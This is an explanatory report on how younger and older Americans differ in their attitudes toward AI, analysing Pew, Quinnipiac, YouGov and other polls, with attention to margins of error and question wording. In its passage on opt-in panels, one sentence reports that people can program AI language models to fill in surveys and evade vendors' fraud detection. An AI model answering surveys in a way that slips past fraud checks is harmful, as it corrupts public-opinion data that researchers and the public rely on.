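# Age differences in public attitudes toward AI risk and the regulation of emerging technology

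## What do surveys about AI measure, and when is an age gap real?

Opinion researchers now regularly ask the public how they feel about artificial intelligence (AI), which harms they expect from it, whether it could end humanity and whether governments should restrain it. They often publish the answers by age. Young adults use AI the most. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, found that 66% of people under 30 in the United States used chatbots such as ChatGPT in February 2026, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. People this comfortable with a new technology might also be less cautious about its long-run dangers. Whether they are matters for proposals to give young people more weight in politics, but finding out from polls takes some care.

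Here, long-horizon caution means willingness to accept sacrifices or delay now to avoid harms that may occur decades or generations from now. An age gap is the share of the youngest group giving an answer minus the share of the oldest group giving the same answer, in percentage points. If 48% of the youngest group and 35% of the oldest expect AI to harm society, the age gap is +13 points.

### Five kinds of question

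A headline about what young people think of AI can rest on any of these:

- General feeling. Pew asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" and offers three answers: more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew has repeated this concern-or-excitement question every year since 2021, and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has the current wording.
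- Expected impact. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), respondents judged whether "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on society over the next 20 years" would be positive or negative, on a five-step scale with "not sure" as a sixth option. They then answered the same question about themselves.
- Worry about particular harms. On work, Pew Research Center asks, "do you think that artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to" more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference, over 20 years.
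- Worry about catastrophe. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were, if at all, that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Catastrophic AI risk covers this possibility and disasters of comparable scale.
- Support for policy. "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" is one of the statements in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, who could agree, disagree or say they were not sure. The institute is a think tank that argues for AI regulation.

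A person's answers to these questions can easily differ. Someone can expect AI to destroy jobs and still feel excited about it, or think extinction is possible and not worry about it. The size of the age gap also depends on the question. The 13-point gap above comes from Pew's February 2026 survey, but the same respondents showed almost no age gap on whether AI is advancing too quickly. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 61% and 65% of each age group said it was.

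None of the five quite measures long-horizon caution. Worry about extinction can concern the long term, but respondents give up nothing by saying they are worried. A policy question involves a sacrifice only if the pollster names one, and agreeing to an off switch requires no sacrifice. In the same poll, the AI Policy Institute also asked about a bill to require safety tests and told respondents that opponents thought it would slow innovation. That question comes closer to measuring long-horizon caution, but the pollster didn't tell respondents how much innovation would slow or what they would lose from the delay.

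Wording also affects answers, though less predictably than one might think. YouGov first asked its extinction question directly after one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected, so the firm ran a second poll that dropped the lead-in, let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and listed AI alongside eight other threats. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity. But in the second, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and only 43% about humanity ending at all, even though anyone with the first concern should logically have the second. Naming a vivid cause seems to raise concern by itself, so the level of concern on any single extinction question is less reliable than a comparison between groups who answered the same one.

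Pew Research Center's long series has a smaller wording problem. In 2021, the concern-or-excitement question opened with a sentence describing AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, and Pew dropped that sentence from 2022 on. The share of adults more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, so the change in wording appears to have had little effect, unless it offset a real shift in opinion that year.

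### Who answers

Pew's respondents belong to a probability panel, which means that Pew recruits them by random sampling and people cannot volunteer. Pew mails letters to a random sample of households from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and invites the adult in each household who has the next birthday (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Methodology*).

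Most people who get the recruitment letter never take part. For the February survey, Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 12% responded to the recruitment survey, 74% of those agreed to join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active when the survey began, and 87% of the panelists Pew then sampled completed it. Multiplying these gives a cumulative response rate of 3%. Although the letters go to people chosen at random, the 3% who take part may still differ from everyone else.

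Pollsters usually correct for uneven response rates by weighting. If people under 30 are 20% of adults but 14% of respondents, the pollster counts each young respondent as about 1.4 people. Pew weights on age, gender, race, education, region, religion, party and 2024 vote, among other things. It also weights on how often people use the internet, which is sensible for a survey about AI. But weighting cannot correct for a difference that no benchmark captures. If the young people who join panels are more curious about technology than other young people with the same schooling and politics, the results will still be biased after weighting.

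An opt-in panel consists of volunteers whom survey firms recruit through banner ads, social media and similar routes. YouGov tries to make its volunteers resemble the country by "sample matching". It draws a random sample from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, selects panelists who match the people in it, and weights the result. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) says opt-in polls can perform about as well as traditional ones in elections, but their record is worse on a broader range of topics. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a 2021 comparison in which three panels of each type, 29,937 adults in all, answered the same questionnaire.

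For age comparisons, the average error in opt-in surveys matters less than its concentration among young respondents. Some opt-in respondents answer with as little effort as possible to collect a reward, and many of them seem to claim to be under 30, perhaps to get past screening questions. When Pew Research Center asked an opt-in sample in 2022 whether they held a license to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of the supposed under-30s said yes, though the true share rounds to zero. In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of under-30s agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew repeated the question word for word on its own panel, the apparent age gap disappeared, with 3% agreeing in every age group. Agree/disagree statements make this problem worse because people who are unsure or confused tend to agree, and because they give careless respondents an easy answer.

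In a larger case, the Bible Society, a British Christian charity, withdrew a study in 2026 after YouGov acknowledged that it had failed to switch on its anti-fraud checks. The society had used YouGov's surveys to announce a religious revival among the young. According to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026), the surveys had appeared to show monthly churchgoing among 18- to 24-year-olds rising from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024. Random samples had never shown the revival. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* notes that in the British Social Attitudes survey, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were churchgoing Christians fell from 8% to 6% over the same years. The problem may be growing, since the political scientist Sean Westwood has shown that people can easily program AI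 language models to fill in opt-in surveys and evade the vendors' fraud detection.

YouGov put its extinction question to an opt-in panel, and the AI Policy Institute also recruited its respondents through web panels. Their age gaps may still be accurate, but a wide gap on a dramatic question needs checking against a probability panel before anyone relies heavily on it.

### Reading a crosstab

Pollsters usually report age results in a crosstab, a table that breaks a survey result down by group, but they don't all use the same age brackets. Pew's youngest bracket is 18 to 29 and the AI Policy Institute's is 18 to 34, so Pew groups people aged 30 to 34 with the middle-aged and the Institute groups them with the young.

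People who answer "not sure" can also create or hide a gap. On AI's effect on society, Gottfried and colleagues found that 8% of under-30s were unsure, compared with 21% of those 65 and over. Among those with a view, 52% of the youngest group and 44% of the oldest expect harm, a gap of 8 points rather than the 13 among all respondents. So a good part of the original gap reflects older people answering "not sure" more often. Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things, and readers should know which one a headline uses. In some surveys, younger people are more often unsure. When the AI Policy Institute asked its own version of the concern-or-excitement question, 13% of voters under 35 were not sure, compared with 1% of those 65 and over.

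Then there is chance. Each age group is a sample of the people that age, and two samples will differ a little even when the populations agree. For shares p1 and p2 in groups of n1 and n2 people, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √( p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2 )

Each fraction under the square root is the variance of one group's share, which measures how much that share would vary if the pollster drew the sample repeatedly. The variances add because the two groups contain different people. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin that covers 95% of the differences that chance alone would produce.

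Take the AI Policy Institute's poll, with 215 respondents aged 18 to 34 and 282 aged 35 to 49, and suppose both groups are near 50%. The fractions are 0.25/215 = 0.00116 and 0.25/282 = 0.00089. They sum to 0.00205, the square root is 0.0453, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.089. Two groups this size have to differ by about 9 points before the difference means anything. (Near 10% or 90% the bar is lower, a little over 5 points.)

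The 9 points do not account for weighting, which always reduces precision somewhat because a few heavily weighted people can swing a result. The design effect measures this loss. *MoE Machine*, an online calculator from the polling firm Langer Research Associates, gives the example that with a design effect of 1.5, a sample of 1,000 is only as precise as an unweighted sample of 667. The institute reports a margin of 4.2 points for its full sample, where the simple formula gives 3.1, which implies a design effect of about 1.85. If that applies equally within each age group, the 9 points become 12.

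A bigger survey helps a great deal, as the comparison with Pew's February sample of 5,119 shows.

| Groups compared | Respondents | Margin before weighting | Margin after weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Policy Institute, 18–34 and 35–49 | 215 and 282 | 8.9 points | about 12 points |
| AI Policy Institute, 18–34 and 65+ | 215 and 306 | 8.7 points | about 12 points |
| Pew, 18–29 and 65+ | 723 and 1,290 | 4.6 points | 5.2 points |

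By this standard, Pew's 13-point age gap on harm to society is real, and so is the 8-point gap that remains when unsure respondents are excluded. An 8-point gap in the smaller poll would be too small to count as real.

The formula assumes a random sample, as Langer Research Associates stress, so for a volunteer panel the margin is at best a rough minimum for the true uncertainty. Checking whether an age gap has widened requires comparing four groups instead of two, and the margin is then over 7 points even with two surveys as precise as Pew's. A crosstab covering many questions is also likely to show some gaps by chance. If two age groups did not differ on any of 20 questions, one question would on average still show a "significant" gap.

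### Young, or born recently?

Even when an age gap is real, a single survey cannot show whether it comes from people's age or their generation, because everyone under 30 in 2026 was also born after about 1996. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* distinguishes three influences. Age is a person's stage of life. Period is the time of the survey, including whatever is then happening to everybody. Birth cohort is the group of people born in the same span of years. Birth year equals survey year minus age, so any two of these determine the third, and no calculation on one survey can show whether today's young adults will keep their views of AI at 60. To separate the influences, researchers need answers to the same question over many years, ideally 50 or more, plus assumptions about how the three influences behave. Pew used six decades of census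 data to show that Millennials' low marriage rate is a generational effect and that their low rate of moving house is not. Its series on whether people are concerned or excited about AI began only in 2021, so it covers far less time than the census data.

For this reason, age brackets are safer than generation labels. Pew Research Center now compares generations only when it has data on each at a similar stage of life. In 2026 the under-30 bracket coincides almost exactly with the adults of Generation Z, which Pew starts with people born in 1997, but in 2021 it also included several birth years of Millennials.

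Even a short series of surveys can rule out some explanations for a change in opinion. McClain and Park found in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) that the share of under-30s more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. Over those five years, about five of the group's twelve birth years aged out and five new ones entered. If the share had stayed at 31% among the people who remained, about 89% of the newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited to bring the total to 55%, but no age group has passed 61% in any year of the series. Replacement alone therefore cannot explain the rise. Much of it has to be period change, a shift in opinion among people who were already in the group.

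## Are younger Americans more enthusiastic about AI than older ones?

Younger Americans are slightly more enthusiastic about AI than older ones, though few of any age are enthusiastic now. In June 2026, 11% of adults under 30 said AI's growing use in daily life made them more excited than concerned, compared with 4% of those 65 and over. In 2021 the figures were 25% and 11%. Concern has changed even more. Older Americans used to be much more concerned than young ones, but by 2026 the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

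### One question, six surveys

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times since November 2021 whether they are more concerned or excited about AI, at intervals of roughly seven to 13 months. McClain and Park break the answers down by age. This table shows the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited. A negative age gap means the oldest group was more concerned than the youngest.

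| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Age gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | −12 |
| December 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | −16 |
| July–August 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | −19 |
| August 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | −20 |
| June 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | −9 |
| June 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | −4 |

In every survey through 2025, each age group was more concerned than the next younger one. The largest increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when concern rose by 13 to 16 points in all four groups. The increase was slightly larger in the older groups, so the age gap widened a little.

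After 2023, concern about AI stayed between 56% and 61% among people 65 and over and between 47% and 51% among those aged 30 to 49. Among under-30s, it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. The oldest group was at 59% in both of those years, so the gap between the youngest and oldest groups narrowed from 20 percentage points to 4 entirely because young people became more concerned.

The June 2026 survey does not establish whether young or old Americans are now more concerned about AI. It had 3,488 respondents, compared with 5,023 in 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025) and 11,201 in 2023 (Pew Research Center, *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*). After weighting, the margin of error was 4.7 points for the 569 respondents under 30 and 3.9 points for the 756 aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, 2026), which gives a margin of about 6 points for the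 difference between the two groups. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from about −10 to +2 points.

The evidence for a change since 2024 is stronger. The gap changed by 16 points, while chance could account for about 9 between two surveys of this precision. The 8-point rise among under-30s in the last year also looks real, since chance would rarely produce more than about 7. Pew added some phone interviews to its previously online-only surveys during this period, but that is unlikely to matter much, since only 189 of the 5,119 people in Gottfried and colleagues' February 2026 survey answered by phone.

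Excitement has fallen in every age group. Here are the percentages who were more excited than concerned.

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Age gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 25 | 21 | 13 | 11 | +14 |
| December 2022 | 19 | 18 | 14 | 10 | +9 |
| July–August 2023 | 17 | 13 | 7 | 4 | +13 |
| August 2024 | 19 | 14 | 7 | 4 | +15 |
| June 2025 | 14 | 15 | 7 | 4 | +10 |
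| June 2026 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 4 | +7 |

The remaining 7-point gap is real, because the margins of error are only about 3 points for shares this low. But it no longer has much to do with being under 30, since people aged 30 to 49 are just as likely to be excited. In 2021, about six young adults were mostly concerned for every five who were mostly excited. By 2026, the ratio was five to one. Among people 65 and over it was about 15 to one, so the oldest Americans are still the least enthusiastic if enthusiasm means the balance between the two feelings.

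Almost everyone missing from both tables felt equally concerned and excited. This group made up about 44% of under-30s in 2021 and about 34% in 2026. So the 24-point rise in concern among under-30s came with a 14-point fall in the excited share and a 10-point fall in the share who felt both equally.

### People aged 50 to 64 became less concerned

The age gap compares only the youngest and oldest groups, so the −4 for 2026 does not reflect the surprising decline in concern among people aged 50 to 64 shown in the concern table. In 2023, 59% of this group were more concerned than excited, almost as many as in the oldest group. The share fell in each later survey, to 56%, 52% and 47%, and they are now the least concerned group. Under-30s were 17 points less concerned than them in 2024 and are now 8 points more concerned, a difference larger than the margin of error of about 6 points.

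On net, they moved from concern to mixed feelings rather than to excitement. The share who were more excited than concerned was 7% in 2023 and 8% in 2026, while the share who were equally excited and concerned (or gave no answer) grew from 34% to 45%.

The share of 50-to-64-year-olds who were more concerned than excited about AI fell by 12 points between 2023 and 2026, and new people entering the bracket explain little of that fall. Over that period, about three of the bracket's fifteen birth years turned 65 and three others turned 50. If 60% of those who left were more concerned than excited, compared with 48% of those who arrived, replacing a fifth of the group would lower its overall share by only 2.4 points.

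Trying AI and finding it less alarming than expected probably doesn't fully explain why concern fell among 50- to 64-year-olds. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of this group using chatbots rose from 25% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. But over the same two years, use also rose from 41% to 61% among people aged 30 to 49, whose concern went up slightly, and from 55% to 66% among under-30s, whose concern went up a lot. Being close to retirement might have helped reassure the 50- to 64-year-olds, although people who have already retired have even less to fear for their jobs and are still the most concerned.

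### Expectations for the next 20 years

Younger Americans were more negative than older ones when Pew asked in February 2026 about AI's impact over 20 years, although they are nearly three times as likely as the oldest group to use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026*, the main report on the survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), concludes that younger Americans stand out for using AI but not for liking it.

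Respondents also judged the effect on themselves. All figures are percentages, and the people not shown mostly expected good and bad effects to balance.

| Age | Society: negative | Society: positive | Society: not sure | Self: negative | Self: positive | Self: not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 48 | 14 | 8 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| 30–49 | 39 | 17 | 12 | 30 | 26 | 17 |
| 50–64 | 38 | 18 | 12 | 28 | 24 | 19 |
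| 65+ | 35 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 17 | 29 |

The age gap in expected harm is smaller for oneself (+9 points) than for society. Excluding unsure respondents still leaves a clear gap for society, between young adults and the three older groups, which are almost identical, with 43% or 44% of each expecting harm.

Among people with a view, the age gap in how they expect AI to affect their own lives nearly disappears. In this group, 42% of the youngest and 39% of the oldest expect a negative effect, while 23% and 24% expect a positive one. The original 9-point gap comes mostly from older people saying they don't know, which is a reasonable answer for a 75-year-old asked about life at 95. People between 30 and 64 are the most hopeful for themselves, and about 30% of those with a view expect AI to be good for them.

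The same panel produced a gap of +13 in February and −4 in June. Some opinions probably changed in those four months, but the two questions also differ in their answer options. The concern-or-excitement question has no "not sure" option, and only 1% of respondents skipped it in June. Older people who have no idea what AI will do to society can say so on the other question, but on this one they have to pick a feeling, and not knowing what a technology will do is a fairly good reason to be more concerned than excited. The questions also cover different subjects. Someone can dislike having AI in daily life now without predicting that society will be worse off in 20 years.

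Teenagers are less pessimistic about AI than adults under 30, so pessimism does not keep increasing as age falls. When Pew asked teenagers about AI's impact over the next 20 years, 36% expected a positive effect on their own lives and 15% a negative one, according to eWeek's *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows*. For society, 31% expected a positive effect and 26% a negative one. Pew ran the teen survey separately, so differences in timing or method may explain some of the contrast with adults under 30. They probably don't explain all of it, because nearly twice as many of those adults expect AI to be bad for them as expect it to be good.

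### Asking about concern on its own

Pew's question requires people to weigh concern against excitement. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll that asked about each separately. In March 2026, live interviewers called random landline and cell phone numbers and asked 1,397 adults how excited they were about AI, and then how concerned, with four levels for each. Quinnipiac reports results by generation instead of age bracket, but its Generation Z, born from 1997 to 2008, is close to Pew's under-30 group.

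| Generation (birth years) | Very or somewhat concerned | Very concerned | Very or somewhat excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation Z (1997–2008) | 78% | 35% | 35% |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 81% | 39% | 41% |
| Generation X (1965–1980) | 79% | 36% | 36% |
| Baby Boomers (1946–1964) | 82% | 39% | 34% |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 72% | 31% | 20% |

Excitement about AI varies by generation, mainly because the Silent Generation has so little. Half of that generation were "not excited at all", compared with 26% of Generation Z. Concern is nearly the same in every generation. It is a little lower in the Silent Generation, but the poll's estimate for that group is the least precise. The margin of error is 3.3 points for the full sample and would be about 7 points for a generation that made up a fifth of it.

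The two formats can give different age gaps because Pew asks people to compare their concern with their excitement, while Quinnipiac measures concern separately. If a younger and an older person are both somewhat concerned about AI, but only the younger is also somewhat excited, Quinnipiac counts both as concerned. In Pew's format, the younger would say "equally" and the older "more concerned than excited", even though their level of concern is the same.

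Suppose two hypothetical groups, one younger and one older, each have 100 people, 80 of whom are concerned about AI. In the younger group, 30 of those 80 are equally concerned and excited, compared with 10 in the older group. The other concerned people in both groups are more concerned than excited. On Quinnipiac's question, there is no age gap in concern. On Pew's, 50 younger people and 70 older people are more concerned than excited, so the gap is −20, the same as Pew's actual gap in 2024.

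Many people are both concerned and excited about AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 80% of adults said they were concerned and 35% said they were excited. These shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must be both. The minimum for Generation Z is 13%. In the Silent Generation, the two shares add up to only 92%, so there may be no overlap.

In 2023 and 2024, young adults may have worried about AI about as much as older adults did but been more excited about it, which could explain the wide age gaps in Pew's results for those years. Quinnipiac's figures can't show whether this is so, because they date from after Pew's gap had mostly closed. Pew's series alone also can't establish whether young adults have since become more worried or just less excited, since either change would make them more likely to answer "more concerned". Both have probably happened. Young adults' fears have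 changed, for instance, as they have become more likely to expect job losses from AI.

The two polls agree reasonably well for 2026. In Quinnipiac's results, Baby Boomers, who make up most of Pew's oldest bracket, differ from Generation Z by 4 points on concern and 1 point on excitement. With differences that small, Pew's question, which compares the two feelings, should also produce a small age gap, and it did.

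Age groups may also give similar answers because the question is too easy to say yes to. When 80% of the public is at least "somewhat" concerned, groups have little room to differ, and that category covers anything from mild unease to real alarm. The share who are "very concerned" is a better test because it has more room to vary, but it ranges only from 31% to 39%, with no steady trend by age.

Quinnipiac also asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and the direction of the age gap again depends on whether "don't know" answers are counted. Among all respondents, 55% of Generation Z and 48% of the Silent Generation said more harm, a gap of +7 points. But 30% of the Silent Generation gave no opinion. Among respondents who gave one, 60% of Generation Z and 69% of the Silent Generation said more harm, a gap of −8 points. Neither gap is precise enough to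 rely on.

### Use, confidence and familiarity

The old picture of younger Americans as more enthusiastic about AI now holds only for behavior. Younger adults led older adults in chatbot use by 43 percentage points in both 2024 and 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, although Pew changed the question's wording in between. Two-thirds of under-30s have heard "a lot" about chatbots, compared with a fifth of people 65 and over. Young adults are also more likely to read the AI summaries at the top of search results (72% versus 38%) and to turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice (20% versus 2%).

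Younger Americans are also more confident in their ability to use chatbots. In the same survey, 31% of under-30s were extremely or very confident, compared with 6% of the oldest group. This is partly because so many older people don't use chatbots, but a gap remains among those who do, with 47% of young users that confident, compared with 26% of the oldest users.

Much of the age gap is now between people under 50 and people over 50. The lead of under-30s over 30- to 49-year-olds in chatbot use fell from 14 points in 2024 to 5 points in 2026. Daily use is about equal, at 31% and 34%. People in their thirties and forties are the most likely to own smart speakers, doorbells and thermostats with AI features, perhaps because more of them own homes.

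Polls differ on how much young workers use AI on the job. Pew found that 41% of workers under 30 ever use chatbots for work tasks, about the same as the 43% of workers aged 30 to 49. In a Quinnipiac University poll, only 21% of Generation Z workers said they were using AI to help them do their jobs, compared with 37% of Millennials and 39% of Generation X. Occasional use might explain the difference, since someone who has tried a chatbot at work a few times could truthfully answer yes to Pew's question and no to Quinnipiac's.

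In both polls, younger Americans reported being more familiar with AI. In Quinnipiac's, 64% of Generation Z felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about it, compared with 29% of Baby Boomers and 11% of the Silent Generation. Generation Z trusts AI only somewhat more than Boomers do: 26% think they can trust the information it generates most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of Boomers. Three-quarters of Generation Z were confident they could tell a real video from an AI-generated one, about twice the share of Boomers, but that confidence may not reflect skill. They were also twice as likely to have shared a video they later found out was AI-generated (38% against 18%), though this may be because they see and share more videos.

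In Quinnipiac's results, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. This doesn't suggest that familiarity makes people relaxed about AI, though those who said they knew a great deal were also more likely to be excited, at 44% compared with 12%. Only about 200 people said they knew a great deal, but the 19-point difference in strong concern is still larger than chance would normally produce. It's less clear what causes what, since people who are already worried about AI have a reason to read up on it.

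## Which harms and benefits of AI do younger and older people expect?

Younger Americans are more likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs, make people less creative and weaken relationships. They also object more to military uses of AI and worry more about its effect on the environment. Age makes little difference to views of AI in education and health care, and misinformation is a leading worry for young voters and for voters in general. Few worries are more common among older people. They seem to worry more about cyberattacks and the loss of blue-collar jobs, but the evidence for both comes from a single poll.

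### Jobs in general

McClain and Park report the percentage of each age group that expects AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years.

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Age gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 61 | 66 | 69 | 58 | +3 |
| 2026 | 73 | 74 | 72 | 63 | +10 |

The 10-point gap in 2026 is larger than the margin of error of about 6 points, and the 12-point rise among under-30s is also too large to be chance. Whether the gap has widened is less certain, because chance could change it by up to about 9 points between two Pew surveys.

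Under-30s used to be less likely than people aged 30 to 64 to expect AI to lead to job losses, but are now about as likely. The age gap exists because people 65 and over are less likely to expect losses. Some of them may be unsure, as they often are on Pew's other questions about the next 20 years. Only 5% of all adults think AI will create more jobs than it removes.

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found a larger age difference when it asked whether AI would increase or decrease job opportunities, without specifying a time frame. In Generation Z, 81% expected a decrease, compared with 71% of Millennials, 67% of Generation X, 66% of Baby Boomers and 57% of the Silent Generation. Excluding people with no opinion narrows the gap between the youngest and oldest generations only from 24 points to 20. The poll reached few members of the Silent Generation, so the 15-point gap between Generation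 Z and Baby Boomers is more reliable, and it is well above the margin of error of about 9 points. Generation Z was 10 points more likely than Millennials to expect a decrease, which is only slightly more than chance would explain, and Pew did not find that difference.

In a third poll, by contrast, under-30s were the least likely to expect AI to decrease the number of jobs. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults through YouGov in May, and 57% of under-30s expected a decrease, compared with 65% of those aged 30 to 44, 70% of those aged 45 to 64 and 66% of those 65 and over. The age gap between the youngest and oldest groups was −9 points, slightly more than the margin of about 8.

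CBS News suggested that younger people may expect less job loss because they know AI better. But the young people in Pew's and Quinnipiac's polls also know AI better than older people do, and they expect more job loss, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

The way CBS News ran its poll may matter more. Respondents had to choose whether AI would increase, decrease or have no effect on the number of jobs, and 21% of under-30s chose an increase, compared with 4% of Generation Z in Quinnipiac's poll. YouGov's respondents are volunteers, and careless volunteers often claim to be young. People who pick answers at random would spread their answers across all three options, which would raise the share expecting more jobs and lower the share expecting fewer. Random answers probably explain only part of the result, since 20% of people 65 and over also expected an increase. Two polls with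 random samples found that the young expect more job loss than the old, and they deserve more weight than one opt-in poll that found the reverse.

### Polls that survey only the young

Some of the most detailed figures on work come from polls that included only young adults, so they can't show whether older people feel differently.

The Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) surveyed 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 in November 2025. AI was seen as a threat to their job prospects by 59%, compared with 48% for outsourcing to other countries and 31% for immigration. Asked about opportunities for themselves, 44% expected AI to take more away and 14% expected it to create more. While 41% thought AI would make work less meaningful, 14% thought it would make work more meaningful. College graduates were more likely to expect to lose opportunities (49%) than people without a degree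 who weren't in college (42%).

The Harvard Institute of Politics' next poll, *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026), had no questions about AI. In it, 70% of students at four-year colleges thought their classmates would have difficulty finding a permanent job. But the students were asked to judge by the current state of the economy, so the result is weak evidence of how much they blame AI.

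For Axios' *Youth poll*, the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 in July and August 2026. Of these, 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios notes that research suggests AI has caused fewer job losses than this. The respondents may still be right, because when one person loses a job to AI, dozens of friends, relatives and former colleagues can truthfully answer yes.

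In the same poll, 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier. This includes anyone who was uneasy about AI in 2025 and is equally uneasy now, so it doesn't measure how many people are comfortable with AI.

### People's own jobs

Young people are pessimistic about the job market, but those who have jobs don't seem especially worried about losing them to AI. When Quinnipiac University asked employed adults whether AI might make their own job obsolete, 26% of Generation Z were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 34% of Millennials, 25% of Generation X and 35% of Boomers.

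Generation Z was therefore less worried than Millennials, but the difference could be due to chance. The poll included 800 employed adults. If each of these generations made up a quarter of them, the gap would have to be about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The safest reading is that this worry has no clear age pattern.

Workers of every generation were less worried about their own jobs than about the job market. The gap is widest in Generation Z, partly because different groups answered the two questions. Everyone could answer whether opportunities would shrink, but only people with jobs could answer whether they worried about losing theirs. A student without a job who fears that AI will eliminate entry-level positions is therefore counted in the 81% who expect fewer opportunities, but not in the figure for people worried about their own jobs.

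Young people express more worry when asked a broader question. In a May 2026 YouGov poll for *The Economist*, 60% of under-30s were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs that they and their families depend on, compared with 51% of all adults. Respondents included students and people out of work, and they could consider a parent's or partner's job as well as their own.

Income may account for some of the difference. In the same poll, 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were worried, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes, and many young adults are in the lower group. Retired people may not depend on anyone's job. So young people seem more exposed to this risk, which is a good reason to worry about it more. Their greater worry doesn't show that they are more fearful by temperament.

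### Creativity, thinking and relationships

In Pew's data, younger and older adults differ more about AI's effect on human abilities than about its effect on jobs. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) analyzed a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 adults in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Respondents said whether greater use of AI would make people better or worse at several things, and how concerned they were that people would become less able to do things on their own.

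| View | 18–29 | 65+ | Age gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will make people worse at thinking creatively | 61% | 42% | +19 |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 58% | 40% | +18 |
| Extremely or very concerned that people will become less able to do things on their own | 57% | 46% | +11 |

All three gaps exceed the margin of about 5 points. Older people were more likely to be unsure, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. Even if every young adult had a view on creativity, 31% of the oldest group would have to be unsure for the gap to disappear among people with a view. Among all adults, 16% were unsure.

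Younger people are also more likely to say chatbots hurt their own creativity. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 25% of under-30s thought chatbots helped their creativity and 20% thought chatbots hurt it. Among people 65 and over, 10% said chatbots helped and 2% said they hurt, but 77% don't use them. Among users, about 30% of the youngest group said chatbots hurt their creativity and 38% said they helped, compared with 9% and 43% of the oldest group.

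Many young people think AI has already made them less creative, so their worry about creativity isn't only a prediction about society. They might be wrong, since Pew asked for their impressions and did not test their creativity. They may also use chatbots for different things than older people do. A student who lets a chatbot draft an essay has more reason to feel less creative than a retiree who asks it about a recipe.

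Young adults are much more likely to expect AI to harm people's relationships, but Gottfried and colleagues found little difference by age in whether people thought chatbots had affected their own. Few people of any age reported an effect. The 18-point gap in expectations therefore seems to come mainly from beliefs about how AI will affect other people, or everyone in the future.

Among people with an opinion, younger and older people are about equally likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in education. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 68% of Generation Z expected this, compared with 60% of Boomers and 47% of the Silent Generation, but 30% of the Silent Generation gave no opinion. Among those who gave one, the shares were 70%, 67% and 66%, even though Generation Z has the most recent experience of school and college.

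### Misinformation and privacy

*What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026), from the student-run Yale Youth Poll, compares young voters with the whole electorate. The poll surveyed 3,429 registered voters in March 2026, including 2,008 aged 18 to 34. Both the young voters and the full sample worried most about AI-generated misinformation and about people thinking less for themselves as they rely more on AI.

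This suggests that worry about misinformation varies little with age, but two groups can both put it at the top of their lists without being equally worried. The full sample also includes the young voters, so the two lists look more alike than separate lists for the young and the old would.

A Quinnipiac question gives some indirect support. Asked what the federal government should do about AI-generated images and audio in political ads, 90% of Generation Z and 86% of Boomers wanted either a ban or mandatory disclosure. Generation Z was somewhat more likely to want a ban (43% to 36%), but that difference is within the margin of error.

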